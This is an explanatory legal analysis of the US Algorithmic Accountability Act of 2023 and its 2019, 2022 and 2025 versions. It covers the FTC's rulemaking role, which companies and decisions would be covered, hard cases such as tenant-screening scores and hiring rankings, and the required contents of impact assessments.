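# The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023: what the US bill would require of companies that automate important decisions

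## What the bill is and where it came from

The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023* was a bill in the US Congress, numbered S. 2892 in the Senate and H.R. 5628 in the House of Representatives. It would have required large companies to study how their automated systems affect people when those systems help to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, medical care or another important service. They would also have had to report some of their findings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Cory Booker of New Jersey and Representative Yvette Clarke of New York, all Democrats, introduced the bill on 21 September 2023. Neither chamber voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Wyden and Clarke introduced new versions later that year.

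If a national property company bought software to score rental applicants, section 3(b)(1) of the bill would require it to assess its whole procedure for accepting or rejecting tenants, including the role of its staff, before launch and for as long as the procedure was in use. The company would have to send the FTC a summary report before launch and another every year. If it found a likely and serious harm to applicants, it would have to try to remove or reduce that harm. It would also have to keep its records for three years after retiring the system. The software vendor would have to assess its own product if the vendor passed a size threshold, which is lower than the property company's. The FTC would publish a small part of each summary report in a searchable public repository, where applicants could see that the landlord automates the decision and find any procedure for contesting it.

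### Why so much would depend on the FTC

The FTC, created in 1914, enforces US consumer protection law across most of the economy and shares the enforcement of competition law with the Justice Department. Its best-known power is to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, a phrase broad enough to cover both a false advertisement and a careless leak of customers' data.

Congress often states a duty in general terms and orders an agency to fill in the details by regulation. Such a regulation binds companies much as a statute does, although a court can strike it down if the agency exceeds the authority Congress gave it. The bill relies almost entirely on this method. Section 3(a) would make it unlawful for a company covered by the bill to violate the FTC's regulations, and section 3(b) lists what those regulations must contain. On a plain reading, no company would have to conduct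 an assessment until the FTC's rules took effect.

The FTC would write the rules through notice and comment, in which the agency publishes a draft, anyone may object, and the agency responds to the main objections when it issues the final text. This would be faster than the procedure the FTC has to use for most of its consumer protection rules, which requires extra hearings. The agency would also have to consult the White House science office, companies, academics, advocates for the people affected, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. The FTC would still have to decide, for instance, what it means for a decision to affect "access to" a service, what format the summary reports should take, and how a company with many systems should choose which to assess first.

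The timetable is correspondingly long. The table gives the latest dates that would have applied if the bill had become law on the day it was introduced and the FTC had used all the time allowed.

| Step | Section | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC issues the rules | 3(b)(1) | 2 years from enactment | 21 September 2025 |
| FTC builds the repository | 6(b)(1)(A)(i) | 180 days from issue of the rules | 20 March 2026 |
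| Rules take effect | 3(b)(3) | 2 years after issue | 21 September 2027 |
| Repository opens to the public | 6(b)(1)(A)(ii) | 180 days from the effective date | 19 March 2028 |
| FTC publishes its first annual report | 6(a) | 1 year from the effective date | 21 September 2028 |

The FTC could have shortened the first two years by working faster, but not the second two, because the bill fixes the time between issuing the rules and their taking effect. Even if the bill had been enacted immediately, companies could still have been waiting in December 2026 for their duties to begin, and the repository could have been finished but closed to everyone outside the FTC. Four years is a long time in this field, and the delay is a drawback of leaving the detail to an agency. Section 7(b)(2) would partly address this by requiring the FTC to review the rules at least once every five years.

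### Impact assessments before algorithms

An impact assessment is a written study in which those responsible for a project describe its likely effects on other people, ideally while the project can still be changed. The idea comes from environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to write a detailed statement of environmental effects before major actions such as building a dam. An agency that has properly studied the harm may still go ahead. Any restraint comes from having to study the effects, compare alternatives and publish the findings.

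Privacy law borrowed the idea of impact assessment. The E-Government Act of 2002 required US federal agencies to assess the privacy effects of new systems that hold personal information. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires companies to do a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in any way likely to put people at high risk.

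The bill's impact assessment would differ from an environmental statement in ways that partly offset each other. An environmental statement is public, whereas section 4(c) would let a company withhold everything in its assessment except what goes into the summary report. But the assessment would have to continue over time, since section 2(12) defines it as "ongoing study and evaluation". Section 3(b)(1)(H) would also add a duty, absent from the environmental statute, to "attempt to eliminate or mitigate" likely material harms that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person's life. How much that duty would require depends on the meaning of "attempt", which the bill does not define.

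### From 2019 to 2025

The first Algorithmic Accountability Act was close to a privacy bill. Barbanel, in *A look at the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019*, traced its influences to the GDPR and California's consumer privacy law. The bill would have required data protection assessments alongside assessments of automated decision systems. Wyden (2019) introduced it in the Senate on 10 April 2019 and described four components, none of which was a public repository. The FTC would write rules requiring assessments of "highly sensitive" algorithms, whether new or already in use. Companies would examine those algorithms and their training data for accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security. They would separately evaluate how well their information systems protected personal data, and correct any problems they found.

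The 2019 bill applied to high-risk systems. According to LegiScan's *US HB2231* (2019), a legislation tracker's record of the House version, these included systems that "may contribute to inaccuracy, bias, or discrimination" and those that helped to decide sensitive matters in consumers' lives by evaluating their behaviour. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected in *How to Fix the Algorithmic Accountability Act* (2019) that this definition was broad, and would have preferred Congress to study the subject further before legislating. The definition was also circular, because a company would have needed some idea whether its system was biased to know whether it had to test for bias. The House bill went to a subcommittee on 11 April 2019 and did not advance further.

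The sponsors then consulted dozens of experts and advocacy groups and rewrote the text. Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office said in *Clarke, Wyden and Booker Introduce Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) that the new bill clarified which algorithms and companies it covered, put effects on consumers first in the assessment, and gave more detail on the structure of reports. The main change was that the duty to assess a system now depended on what people used it to decide, so a company no longer had to estimate the system's danger to know whether the duty applied. Privacy, which had required a separate assessment, became one part of a single assessment, as it is in section 4(a)(3) of the 2023 text. The duty to act on the findings also seems to have become milder, if Wyden's 2019 speech is a fair guide to the first bill. He spoke of correcting any issues found, while the 2023 text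 requires companies to attempt to mitigate the serious ones. The Senate referred the 2022 bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 3 February 2022. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022* (2022) records no later action and marks the bill dead.

The 2023 bill kept the design of its 2022 predecessor, including the official title and two central terms, "automated decision system" and "augmented critical decision process" (the whole procedure, people included, that uses such a system to make an important decision). ChatGPT had been released between the two bills, and Senator Ron Wyden's office stressed in *Wyden, Booker and Clarke Introduce Bill to Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the new bill would apply to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The bill does not contain the word "generative", but its definition of an automated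 decision system is wide enough to cover a chatbot whose output serves as a basis for a decision, so no amendment was needed.

The Senate sent S. 2892 to the same committee as before, where it stayed. H.R. 5628 got slightly further. The Benton Institute's *Legislative Solutions To Protect Kids Online And Ensure Americans' Data Privacy Rights* (2024) shows it on the agenda of a House subcommittee hearing on 17 April 2024, in a list headed by the draft American Privacy Rights Act, a proposal for a general federal privacy law. *The American Privacy Rights Act Puts People in Control of Their Data*, from the parent House Energy and Commerce Committee, confirms the date and describes the hearing as covering privacy legislation and "other proposals to protect kids online". Duball's *US House subcommittee kicks off draft American Privacy Rights Act consideration* reported that members and witnesses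 kept returning to the privacy draft. A place on that agenda is therefore weak evidence of interest in Clarke's bill.

The idea of assessing algorithms advanced further in Congress than the bill itself. On 23 May 2024 the same subcommittee approved a revised privacy draft and sent it to the full committee. Akin's *E&C Subcommittee Advances Privacy Bill with Revised Covered Algorithms Provision* (2024) noted that the draft had its own provisions on impact assessments of algorithms, but it did not become law either.

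The proposal is before the present Congress as two bills. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2164, dates from 25 June 2025. It has the same eleven sections as the 2023 bill and repeats its duties and deadlines word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), H.R. 5511, followed on 19 September 2025. Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office (2025) calls the Senate bill its companion, but the two now differ. According to the summary in Congress Docket's *To direct the Federal Trade Commission to require impact assessments*, the House bill is built around a new term, "covered algorithm", with the same size thresholds and the same deadlines for the FTC.

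In early September 2026, LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) still listed S. 2164 in the Senate Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's entry for the House bill listed H.R. 5511 in the Energy and Commerce Committee, with no action recorded on either since referral. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless the two chambers pass one of them first. If S. 2164 became law in December 2026, the FTC's rules would be due by December 2028 and could take effect as late as December 2030.

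All the sponsors are Democrats, eight in the Senate (down from twelve when the 2023 bill was introduced) and 31 in the House. Republicans have controlled both chambers since January 2025, which largely explains why the bill is stalled now. Party control explains the earlier standstills less well, because Democrats held both chambers when the 2022 bill died and held the Senate the whole time S. 2892 was pending.

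### The sponsors' case

The sponsors present the bill as the modest option. *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2023*, a summary from Senator Ron Wyden's office, calls it "a targeted response to problems already being created by AI and automated systems" and contrasts it with proposals for new agencies, burdensome licensing or broad new categories of liability. The sponsors argue that consumers and regulators do not know where companies have automated important decisions, so they cannot hold anyone to account or make informed choices. They also say companies lack a clear structure for examining their own systems.

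Most of this description fits the text. The bill would create no new agency, though it would set up a new bureau inside the FTC and add 75 staff. It would not create a licence either. A company would have to file its summary report before launching a system, but the bill doesn't require it to wait for the FTC's approval. The FTC and state officials would enforce the law, and the bill gives individuals no right to sue. The word "targeted" is more debatable. Wyden's office says the relevant systems range from the newest generative AI to "simple rules-based automation", which includes a lot of ordinary business software whenever a company uses it for a decision on the bill's list.

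The bill would require companies to look for differences in how well a system works for different groups, which might give enforcers of existing anti-discrimination laws more evidence. Clarke said at the 2023 launch that lines of code could no longer "remain exempt from our anti-discrimination laws", but those laws contain no general exemption for software, and the bill would not change them.

The 2023 bill's endorsers were mostly civil rights, consumer and digital rights organisations, including Color of Change, Consumer Reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Anti-Defamation League. The engineers' association IEEE also endorsed it. No technology company is on the list. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has backed every version since 2019, including the latest (EPIC, 2025).

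The sponsors cite specific failures as evidence for the bill. Booker cited hospital software that understated the health needs of Black patients. Wyden's office cited a system, exposed by *Wired*, that led to patients being refused pain medication because it had counted their pets' prescriptions as their own. It also cited a lawsuit alleging that a tenant-screening system disproportionately rejected Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored their federal housing vouchers. The office argues that proper assessments could have mitigated these harms. That is easy to believe in the medication case, since section 4(a)(7) would require a company to document the quality of its data, and doing so might catch pets' prescriptions recorded under their owners' names. It is harder to believe in the tenant case, because a screening company may already know that its score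 leaves out housing vouchers. An assessment would then tell it nothing new, and any improvement would have to come from the duty to attempt a remedy or from the prospect of the FTC reading the report.

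## Which decisions, systems and companies the bill covers

The bill could cover a tenant-screening score like the one in that lawsuit, depending on what the landlord does with the score and on the size of the companies that sell and buy it. Under the linked definitions in Section 2, a company would have duties if it used or supplied an automated decision system for making critical decisions.

### The system and the process around it

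Under section 2(2) of the U.S. Senate text, an automated decision system is any "system, software, or process" that performs a computation, "the result of which serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". Machine learning, statistics and artificial intelligence appear in the definition only as examples, so a system can qualify without using any of them. The definition excludes only "passive computing infrastructure", which section 2(13) describes as intermediary technology that "does not influence or determine the outcome of a decision". That section lists web hosting, domain registration, networking, caching, data storage and cybersecurity. A firm would therefore have no obligations under the bill merely for hosting a landlord's website.

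The list of exclusions is unclear in some cases. For example, a landlord's security software might mistake an applicant for a bot and discard her form. Cybersecurity is on the list, but the software has determined the outcome. The more natural reading is that the general description takes priority over the listed examples, so security software would lose the exclusion once it started turning people away. The FTC could clarify this in its guidance.

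Section 2(1) defines an augmented critical decision process as a "process, procedure, or other activity" that uses an automated decision system "to make a critical decision". For a landlord, the system might be software that scores applicants from 0 to 100 based on their records. The process would also include the application form, the cut-off below which the landlord rejects people, the employee who handles borderline files, and any appeal. Two landlords could use the same system in different processes, with one automatically rejecting everyone who scores under 70 and the other having a manager phone them first. Harm can come from the system, if it misjudges older applicants, or from the rest of the process, if a landlord sets a foolish cut-off for an accurate score.

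Section 3(b)(1)(A) would require companies to assess both automated decision systems and the augmented critical decision processes that use them. However, section 3(b)(1)(H) would require them to attempt a remedy only for an impact "made by an augmented critical decision process". A vendor that only sells a score could therefore argue that this duty falls on its customers. Even if that argument succeeded, section 4(a)(9) would still require the vendor to identify likely harms and assess ways of reducing them.

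### The eight fields

Section 2(8) defines a critical decision as one with "any legal, material, or similarly significant effect on a consumer's life". The effect must relate to "access to or the cost, terms, or availability of" something in one of the fields the bill lists. The examples in the last column do not come from the bill.

| Section | Field | What the text names within it | Illustration |
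|---|---|---|---|
| 2(8)(A) | Education and vocational training | Assessment, accreditation, certification | Software grades a licensing exam |
| 2(8)(B) | Employment | Workers management, self-employment | A delivery app suspends a courier |
| 2(8)(C) | Essential utilities | Electricity, heat, water, internet or telecommunications access, transportation | An electricity supplier sets a new customer's deposit |
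| 2(8)(D) | Family planning | Adoption services, reproductive services | An agency's software matches children with adopters |
| 2(8)(E) | Financial services | Services of mortgage companies, mortgage brokers and creditors | A lender sets an interest rate |
| 2(8)(F) | Healthcare | Mental healthcare, dental, vision | Software decides who gets the earliest appointment |
| 2(8)(G) | Housing or lodging | Rental and short-term housing or lodging | A landlord rejects an applicant |
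| 2(8)(H) | Legal services | Private arbitration, mediation | A platform proposes the terms of a settlement |

Section 2(6) defines a "consumer" as an individual, so the term includes workers and students even if they buy nothing. The definition of a critical decision covers cost and terms as well as access, so a decision can be critical even when the person gets what she asked for. For example, the definition covers a lender's decision to approve a loan at a very high interest rate as well as a decision to refuse one.

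Section 2(8)(I) would let the FTC add, by rulemaking, any other service, program or opportunity with comparable effects on people's lives. Section 3(b)(1)(I)(iv) would separately have it define the existing fields where it saw a need. It could decide, for instance, whether a campsite counts as lodging, but nothing in the text would let it remove a field. One candidate for addition is public accommodations, meaning roughly shops, restaurants and other businesses open to everyone. A separate bill of Clarke's, the U.S. House's *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), lists them, but the Algorithmic Accountability Act does not. If a supermarket used face recognition to turn away suspected thieves, its decisions about shoppers would probably fall outside the 2023 bill until the FTC added that field.

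### Hard cases

The bill's definition of an automated decision system includes software that few people would call artificial intelligence. For example, a landlord might enter an applicant's monthly income and the rent into a spreadsheet that divides income by rent and turns the cell red if the result is below 3. The formula qualifies because it uses computation and the colour serves as a basis for accepting or rejecting the tenant. It can also do real harm. An applicant who earns $1,500 a month, and whose housing voucher covers all but $400 of a $1,500 rent, would score 1 and fail, although she would score 3.75 and pass if the formula used only her share of the rent.

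The company that makes the spreadsheet program is in a different position from the landlord who wrote the formula, because a blank spreadsheet doesn't influence anyone's application. This suggests that the program is passive infrastructure, or at least not a basis for a decision. Read literally, the definition could also cover long division on paper, which is a process that uses computation, but the word "automated" in the defined term weighs against reading it that broadly.

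One company computes a credit score, and a lender uses it to set a cut-off and an interest rate, usually after looking at income and debts as well. The scoring company would be supplying an automated decision system, because it sells the score for use in lending decisions and the score need only be one basis for them. If it sold the same score to landlords and phone companies, many decision processes would use the same system. Each large user would have to assess its own process, and the scoring company might know little about any of those processes.

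Suppose software ranks 400 job applicants and the employer tells the hiring manager she is free to ignore the ranking. If she reads only the top 20 files and hires the person ranked twelfth, the ranking has contributed to that hire and to the rejection of the 380 people whose files she never opened. That makes it "a basis" for those decisions, because the phrase does not require the result to be the only basis, or even the main one. Her freedom to ignore the ranking would matter only if she did ignore it. An employer that ran the ranking but showed it to nobody could fairly say that it was not a basis for any decision.

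The employer might then argue that the manager made the decision herself, so the process did not use a system "to make a critical decision", as section 2(1) requires. That argument looks weak because, on a plain reading, the process as a whole makes the decision, and the word "augmented" suggests that people take part in it.

It is harder to say whether the bill covers a job advertisement that only some people see. For example, an online platform's software might show a warehouse vacancy mostly to young men. A woman of 55 who never sees it has not been refused the job, and she could find the vacancy elsewhere. But the effect need only relate to "access to" employment or its "availability", and she cannot apply for a job she has not heard of. Much depends on whether the effect on her life is material. Missing one advertisement probably is not material, but missing most advertisements for well-paid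 work in her town may be. The answer would also depend on how the FTC defined access and availability under section 3(b)(1)(I)(i). If its definitions included advertising, the platform and the employer that chose the audience could both have to assess their processes.

General-purpose language models raise the same difficulty for suppliers. An employer that had a chatbot score résumés would be using an automated decision system, whatever the model's maker intended. The maker's own duty depends on section 2(7)(A)(ii)(II), which covers a supplier that develops a system for use in critical decision processes or "reasonably expects" companies above the bill's size thresholds to use it that way. A model built to write, program and answer questions seems not to meet the first test. The bill gives no criteria for the second, and its wording supports arguments both for and against covering such a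 model.

A maker whose sales staff pitch the model to recruitment departments plainly expects recruiters to use it. Section 3(b)(1)(C) would also require large companies to disclose their status to the suppliers of the systems they deploy, and after a few hundred such notices a maker could hardly claim that it didn't expect this use. But expecting a use means more than foreseeing that it might happen. If foresight were enough, the maker of the spreadsheet program could be covered too. The clause also refers to what the supplier itself expects, so a supplier could protect itself by never asking how its system is used. The wording "should expect" would prevent that.

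A maker could forbid the use of its model in hiring or lending, and section 4(a)(6) would require covered entities to consider limits of this kind. Such a ban would be good evidence that the maker does not expect the use if it enforces the ban, but poor evidence if it knows its customers ignore it. Models that anyone can download are a harder case. Offering one under a licence is probably enough to "deploy" it under section 2(9), but the maker may have no dealings with the users and so receive no notices from them. Under the current text, two similar models could be treated differently because their makers knew different things about their customers. The FTC would do well to replace that test with one based on something it can check.

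### "A basis" compared with narrower tests

The bill's phrase "serves as a basis" is a easier test to meet than those in two existing laws. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European rule on automated decisions, applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't cover a decision that a manager genuinely reviews. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, on automated hiring tools, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. An employer can argue that this doesn't include a ranking its managers often override.

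The definition in a New York State Senate bill covers both software whose output serves as "an integral part" of a consequential action and computation that only facilitates a human decision, so it is broader than the quoted phrase suggests. The *No Robot Bosses Act* (2025), a U.S. House bill about workplace software, is at least as broad as the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would cover computation that helps to "make or aid decisions" and even computation that only collects observations.

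The low bar is there for a good reason. Under a stricter test, a company could avoid coverage by having an employee click to approve each result, and outsiders would find it hard to show how much thought the employee gave it. But the low bar also means that the bill covers a lot of software that only slightly influences a decision.

The 2025 House bill instead uses the term "covered algorithm". According to Congress Docket, this is a computational process that uses machine learning, natural language processing, artificial intelligence or similar techniques and affects a consequential action. It may do so by ranking information, making a decision or helping a person to make one. The landlord's spreadsheet might well be excluded, because simple division has little in common with machine learning. Clarke's civil rights bill uses the same term, and the U.S. House text of that bill includes other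 techniques only if they are "of similar or greater complexity". The job advertisement fits the definition more clearly than the spreadsheet does, since ranking information is one of the examples.

The House bill also uses one term where the 2023 bill uses two. A company would assess an algorithm, and would consider the clerk who handles borderline files only as part of the setting in which the algorithm is used. The U.S. Senate bill of 2025 keeps the 2023 definitions and thresholds. A landlord's spreadsheet could therefore be covered by one of these two bills but not the other.

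### How a company becomes a covered entity

A company would have duties only if it met one of the tests in section 2(7)(A). The dollar amounts would rise with inflation.

| Route | What the company does | Further test | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large user | Deploys an augmented critical decision process | Over $50 million in average annual gross receipts, or over $250 million in equity value | 2(7)(A)(i)(I) |
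| User with much data | Deploys such a process | Uses identifying information about more than 1 million consumers, households or devices to develop or deploy automated systems | 2(7)(A)(i)(II) |
| Controlled company | Deploys such a process | A company that meets either test above substantially owns, operates or controls it | 2(7)(A)(i)(III) |
| Supplier | Deploys an automated decision system for use in such a process by a company in one of the rows above | Over $5 million in average annual gross receipts, or over $25 million in equity value | 2(7)(A)(ii) |
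| Look-back | Need not still qualify | Qualified by any route above within the previous 3 years | 2(7)(A)(iii) |

The bill averages receipts over three tax years, or over the company's whole life if it is younger. Because of this averaging and the look-back, one bad year would not release a company from its duties. The equity test covers young firms that investors value highly but that earn little. A start-up with $2 million in sales and a valuation of $300 million would be a covered entity as soon as it used an automated tool to choose its staff. The bill refers to companies "deemed" to have enough equity to qualify, but does not explain who would decide this.

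The data test counts only information that the company uses to develop or deploy automated systems, so a florist with 1.2 million names on a plain mailing list would not meet it. The automated system need not be the one used for the critical decision. For example, a small games studio that feeds data from two million phones into ad-targeting software would meet the test. If it also screened job applicants with an automated tool, it would have to assess the screening. Section 3(b)(1)(J) leaves the FTC to explain in guidelines how to count a household with four people and nine devices.

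Congresswoman Yvette Clarke's office describes the 2025 bill as requiring "large companies" to assess the systems they "use and sell". The word "large" can overstate the size of the sellers, since a software firm with $5 million in receipts may employ only a few dozen people.

### Companies outside the FTC's jurisdiction

Section 2(7)(A) limits covered entities to those under the FTC's jurisdiction, so none of these routes would cover an organisation that the FTC cannot regulate. The U.S. Code's *Unfair methods of competition unlawful; prevention by Commission* excludes banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions, common carriers and airlines from that jurisdiction. A common carrier is a business, such as a telephone company or a railway, that offers to carry messages, goods or people for the public. The FTC also lists nonprofits and insurance companies among its exceptions.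 BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes for business, more precisely describes "most" nonprofits as outside the FTC's jurisdiction and insurance as within it only in certain circumstances.

The bill does not cover government bodies either. Mökander, Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *The US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 vs. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, criticised the previous version for this. Their example was software that helps local governments choose which families child welfare agencies should investigate, a decision at least as serious as most of those on the bill's list. They also objected that such systems increasingly affect "citizens" and not only "consumers". In the 2023 text "consumer" means any individual, so the word itself does little to narrow the bill. Government bodies are left out because the bill makes the FTC the regulator.

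These limits apply across the eight fields. A mortgage lender that is not a bank would have to assess how it approves loans, but a bank making the same decision would not. In education, where most universities are public or nonprofit, the bill would mainly reach for-profit colleges and the companies that sell testing and admissions software. Many hospitals are also nonprofits, so the same limit would apply to them.

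The exceptions are narrower than the names of the industries suggest. *The Federal Trade Commission*, a legal reference work, explains that a carrier is exempt from FTC jurisdiction only while it is acting as a carrier. It cites a federal court decision that let the agency pursue AT&T Mobility for slowing the data service of customers who had paid for unlimited data. Under a 1999 provision reproduced in the U.S. Code (2022), a company does not share a bank's exemption merely because it belongs to the same group. The same reference work adds that a company under FTC jurisdiction does not become exempt by acting on behalf of an exempt organisation.

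This last rule matters for suppliers. Suppose a large bank, which is not a covered entity, buys a credit score from a vendor with $8 million in receipts. The vendor's status depends on whether its customer "meets the requirements described in clause (i)", and clause (i) contains only the tests of activity, size, data and control. The jurisdiction test comes in the opening words, before the clause begins. Read literally, the bill would cover the vendor even though it does not cover the bank. This is an inference from the drafting, and a court might think that Congress did not intend this result. If the inference is right, the bill would reach many of the systems that exempt companies buy. It would be less likely to reach systems sold to governments, because the clause refers to a "person, partnership, or corporation" and courts usually presume that a "person" in a federal statute is not a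 government.

### A landlord and its vendor

A landlord with average receipts of $60 million that uses a vendor's scores to choose tenants would be a covered entity, because it deploys an augmented critical decision process and is over the $50 million threshold. If the vendor averages $8 million, it would also be covered, because it sells a system for this kind of decision to a large enough customer. The landlord would have to tell the vendor that it is a covered entity, since the vendor might not otherwise know which of its customers bring it under the bill. The vendor would assess its scoring system, the landlord would assess its whole procedure for choosing tenants, and each would send the FTC a summary report.

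If the vendor averages only $3 million, the bill covers only the landlord. The landlord would still have to assess its procedure, including the score. It could ask the vendor what records go into the score and how well the score predicts missed rent, but the bill would not require the vendor to answer. Under section 4(a)(12)(A), the landlord would record what it could not assess because it lacked information about someone else's system. The vendor could volunteer a report to the FTC under section 3(b)(1)(F), and the landlord could make cooperation a condition of the contract. The landlord's duties would apply under section 3(a)(2) "regardless of specific agreements between entities or consumers", so a confidentiality clause would not excuse it from them.

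The smaller vendor might still be covered. It would be if its equity were worth more than $25 million, or if it had qualified at any time in the previous three years. It could also qualify through the data test, however low its receipts, since a screening company may hold records on several million people. This would apply if the vendor sold a finished "accept" or "decline" instead of a score, because it would then arguably be selling a complete decision process, and section 2(9) treats offering something for sale as deploying it.

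### Small firms and outsourcing

The Center for Data Innovation argued that it made little sense for the first bill to exempt most companies from a rule about serious harm, because a company's size has nothing to do with whether its decisions are dangerous. This is plainly right for the individual, since losing a flat to a bad score harms a family just as much whether the landlord owns 50 flats or 50,000.

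The later versions address part of the objection. The Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 Section-by-Section* shows that the 2022 bill already had the lower threshold for suppliers, which the Center did not mention when describing the 2019 bill. Small companies often buy their software, and under the newer text the landlord with 50 flats would be exempt while the maker of its screening product might not be. If an assessment led the maker to improve the product, the small landlord's applicants would benefit too.

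That works only when the supplier also sells to large customers. A vendor with $20 million in receipts could score applicants for 120,000 homes, owned by 3,000 landlords with 40 flats each, and have no duties as a supplier because none of its customers is big enough. A threshold based on the number of people a system judges would answer the objection better. The bill's data test is similar, but it counts the people whose information a company uses, not the decisions it affects.

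The usual reason for exempting small firms is cost. Mökander and colleagues accept that compliance is a greater burden for these firms and can keep newcomers out of markets that a few companies already dominate. They still think the exemption exposes people to unnecessary risk, and they prefer the approach of the European Union's AI Act, then a proposal. It would apply the same requirements to systems whatever the size of the company, while helping small firms with the expense. The Center instead wanted assessments to be voluntary, with some protection from liability for companies that did them, so its point about size was more an argument against the bill's design than a call to cover smaller firms.

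Mökander and colleagues also worried that a large company could escape the bill by hiring a smaller one to make its automated decisions, using some "creative accounting". They thought the 2022 text was unclear about this. Most versions of the tactic would fail under the 2023 text. A landlord that buys a score still uses a process containing an automated decision system, whoever wrote the software. Setting up a small subsidiary would not help either, because a company that a larger one owns or controls takes on its parent's status when it deploys a decision process. The receipts tests also count companies under common control as one, following section 448(c)(2) of the tax code.

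The worry is stronger if the landlord hands over the entire decision. An independent contractor with $3 million in receipts might receive the applications, run the software and send back a list of tenants. The landlord could then argue that it deploys nothing and is only a "third-party decision recipient", which section 2(16) defines as a company, other than the covered entity, that receives the results of someone else's automated decisions. The better reading is that the landlord still "uses" the process under section 2(9), because it grants or refuses leases based on the list. Otherwise companies could avoid the bill by contracting out their decisions. The text does not settle the matter explicitly, but the FTC could do so by addressing decisions made on a company's behalf in its rules.

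So outsourcing would seldom remove the large company's duty, but it could make the assessment worse. A landlord that relied on a very small vendor could truthfully report that it knew little about how the vendor's score worked, and the bill does not prevent it from choosing such a vendor for that reason.

### Decisions or software

The bill defines its scope by what people use software for, and it sets no minimum for how sophisticated the software must be. Mökander and colleagues consider this its main strength. A law about "AI systems" has to define AI, and it needs revision as the techniques change. Automation also ranges from a clerk with a calculator to a procedure with no staff, with many mixtures of fixed rules, statistical models and human judgment in between. A law that applied only to certain techniques would have to draw a line somewhere in that range. The example of the voucher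 holder turned away by a one-line formula supports the bill's approach.

The Center for Data Innovation would have dropped the requirement of automation altogether. It argued that the same rules should apply to any decision that can do serious harm, whether a person or a program makes it, and that singling out programs implies they are less trustworthy. The 2023 bill partly addresses this objection, because section 4(a)(1) would require a company to evaluate the procedure that a new automated one replaces, including its known harms, which would put the comparison with human judgment on record. But a company that had never automated anything would have nothing to assess, however prejudiced its staff. That limit can be defended on practical grounds, since software applies the same mistake to every applicant and a company can test software by running it again. These are reasons to start with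 automated decisions, but they don't show that human decisions are safe.

Chilson et al. (2022) made the opposite complaint in *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations*. They wrote that an algorithm is any set of instructions for a computer, and that proposals of this kind would affect computational tools throughout the economy because they hardly distinguish between types of algorithm. The bill's definition of an automated decision system supports their point. A program that sorts rental applications by date of arrival computes an order, and a landlord who works down the list uses that order as a basis for choosing tenants. Shift-planning software falls under "workers management". A hotel chain's pricing software affects the cost of short-term lodging, and a taxi app's affects the cost of transportation.

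The definition of a critical decision narrows the bill. In 2019 the Center gave the example of a clothing retailer that records its customers' gender to decide how much floor space to give each range. The first bill would have treated this as high-risk because of the kind of data involved. Under the 2023 text the retailer would have nothing to assess, because the layout of a shop floor is not on the list of critical decisions. Many of the hotel and taxi cases should also fall outside the bill, since a few dollars on the price of a room rarely have a material effect on anyone's life. But a cautious lawyer would still have reason to include them, because the definition covers "any legal, material, or similarly significant effect" and a hotel's guests may include a family that has lost its home.

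The FTC could limit the work by defining the fields narrowly. Its guidelines on what to assess first, under section 3(b)(1)(K), would also help a company with 200 small tools and two important ones. But the text provides for an order of priority and no exemptions, so the 200 small tools would still need to be assessed. Chilson and his co-authors are therefore right that the bill would cover ordinary software, at least in larger companies and their suppliers. Their objection is weaker if the assessment of a date-sorting program can be a page long. The FTC would have room to allow that, because section 4(a) would require each step only "to the extent possible" and "as applicable", as the agency determines.

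## What an impact assessment would have to contain

If the landlord with $60 million in receipts used a vendor's score to choose tenants, Section 4(a) of the U.S. Senate text would require it to do thirteen things for its impact assessment. A few are actions, such as testing the system and training staff. Most would require it to study something and write it down, which it could do without treating any applicant differently. The last column of the table shows what each paragraph of Section 4(a) would leave the company to decide.

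| Paragraph | What the company would have to do | What it could still decide |
|---|---|---|
| (1) | Describe the procedure that a new automated one replaces, with its known failures, and the purpose of the new one | Whether to automate |
| (2) | Record whom it consulted, on what terms, and why it rejected any advice | Whether to follow the advice |
| (3) | Keep testing privacy risks and protections | Which protections to adopt |
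| (4) | Keep testing performance, overall and for different groups | What counts as success |
| (5) | Train staff and contractors about harms documented in similar systems | How to train them |
| (6) | Consider whether to limit or forbid some uses | Whether to impose a limit |
| (7) | Keep records of the data's sources, consent and quality | Whether to ask for consent |
| (8) | Examine notice, explanation, appeal and opt-out | Whether to offer any of them |
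| (9) | Identify likely material harms and assess remedies | Which remedy to try (section 3(b)(1)(H) adds the duty to try) |
| (10) | Describe its development records, with dates and contacts | How much to document |
| (11) | List tools, data or standards that would help | Whether to acquire them |
| (12) | Record what it attempted and found infeasible, and why | The initial judgment of what is infeasible |
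| (13) | Carry out any other study the FTC calls for | Nothing |

Other laws may remove some of this freedom. Under US credit reporting law, for example, a landlord who rejects an applicant because of a screening report already has to tell her that the report was the reason.

### The old procedure, the data and the system

Before launching the new procedure, the landlord would describe how its managers had chosen tenants until then, including any failures it knew of, such as a branch that had turned away families with children. It would also explain why it needed the new procedure and what benefits it expected.

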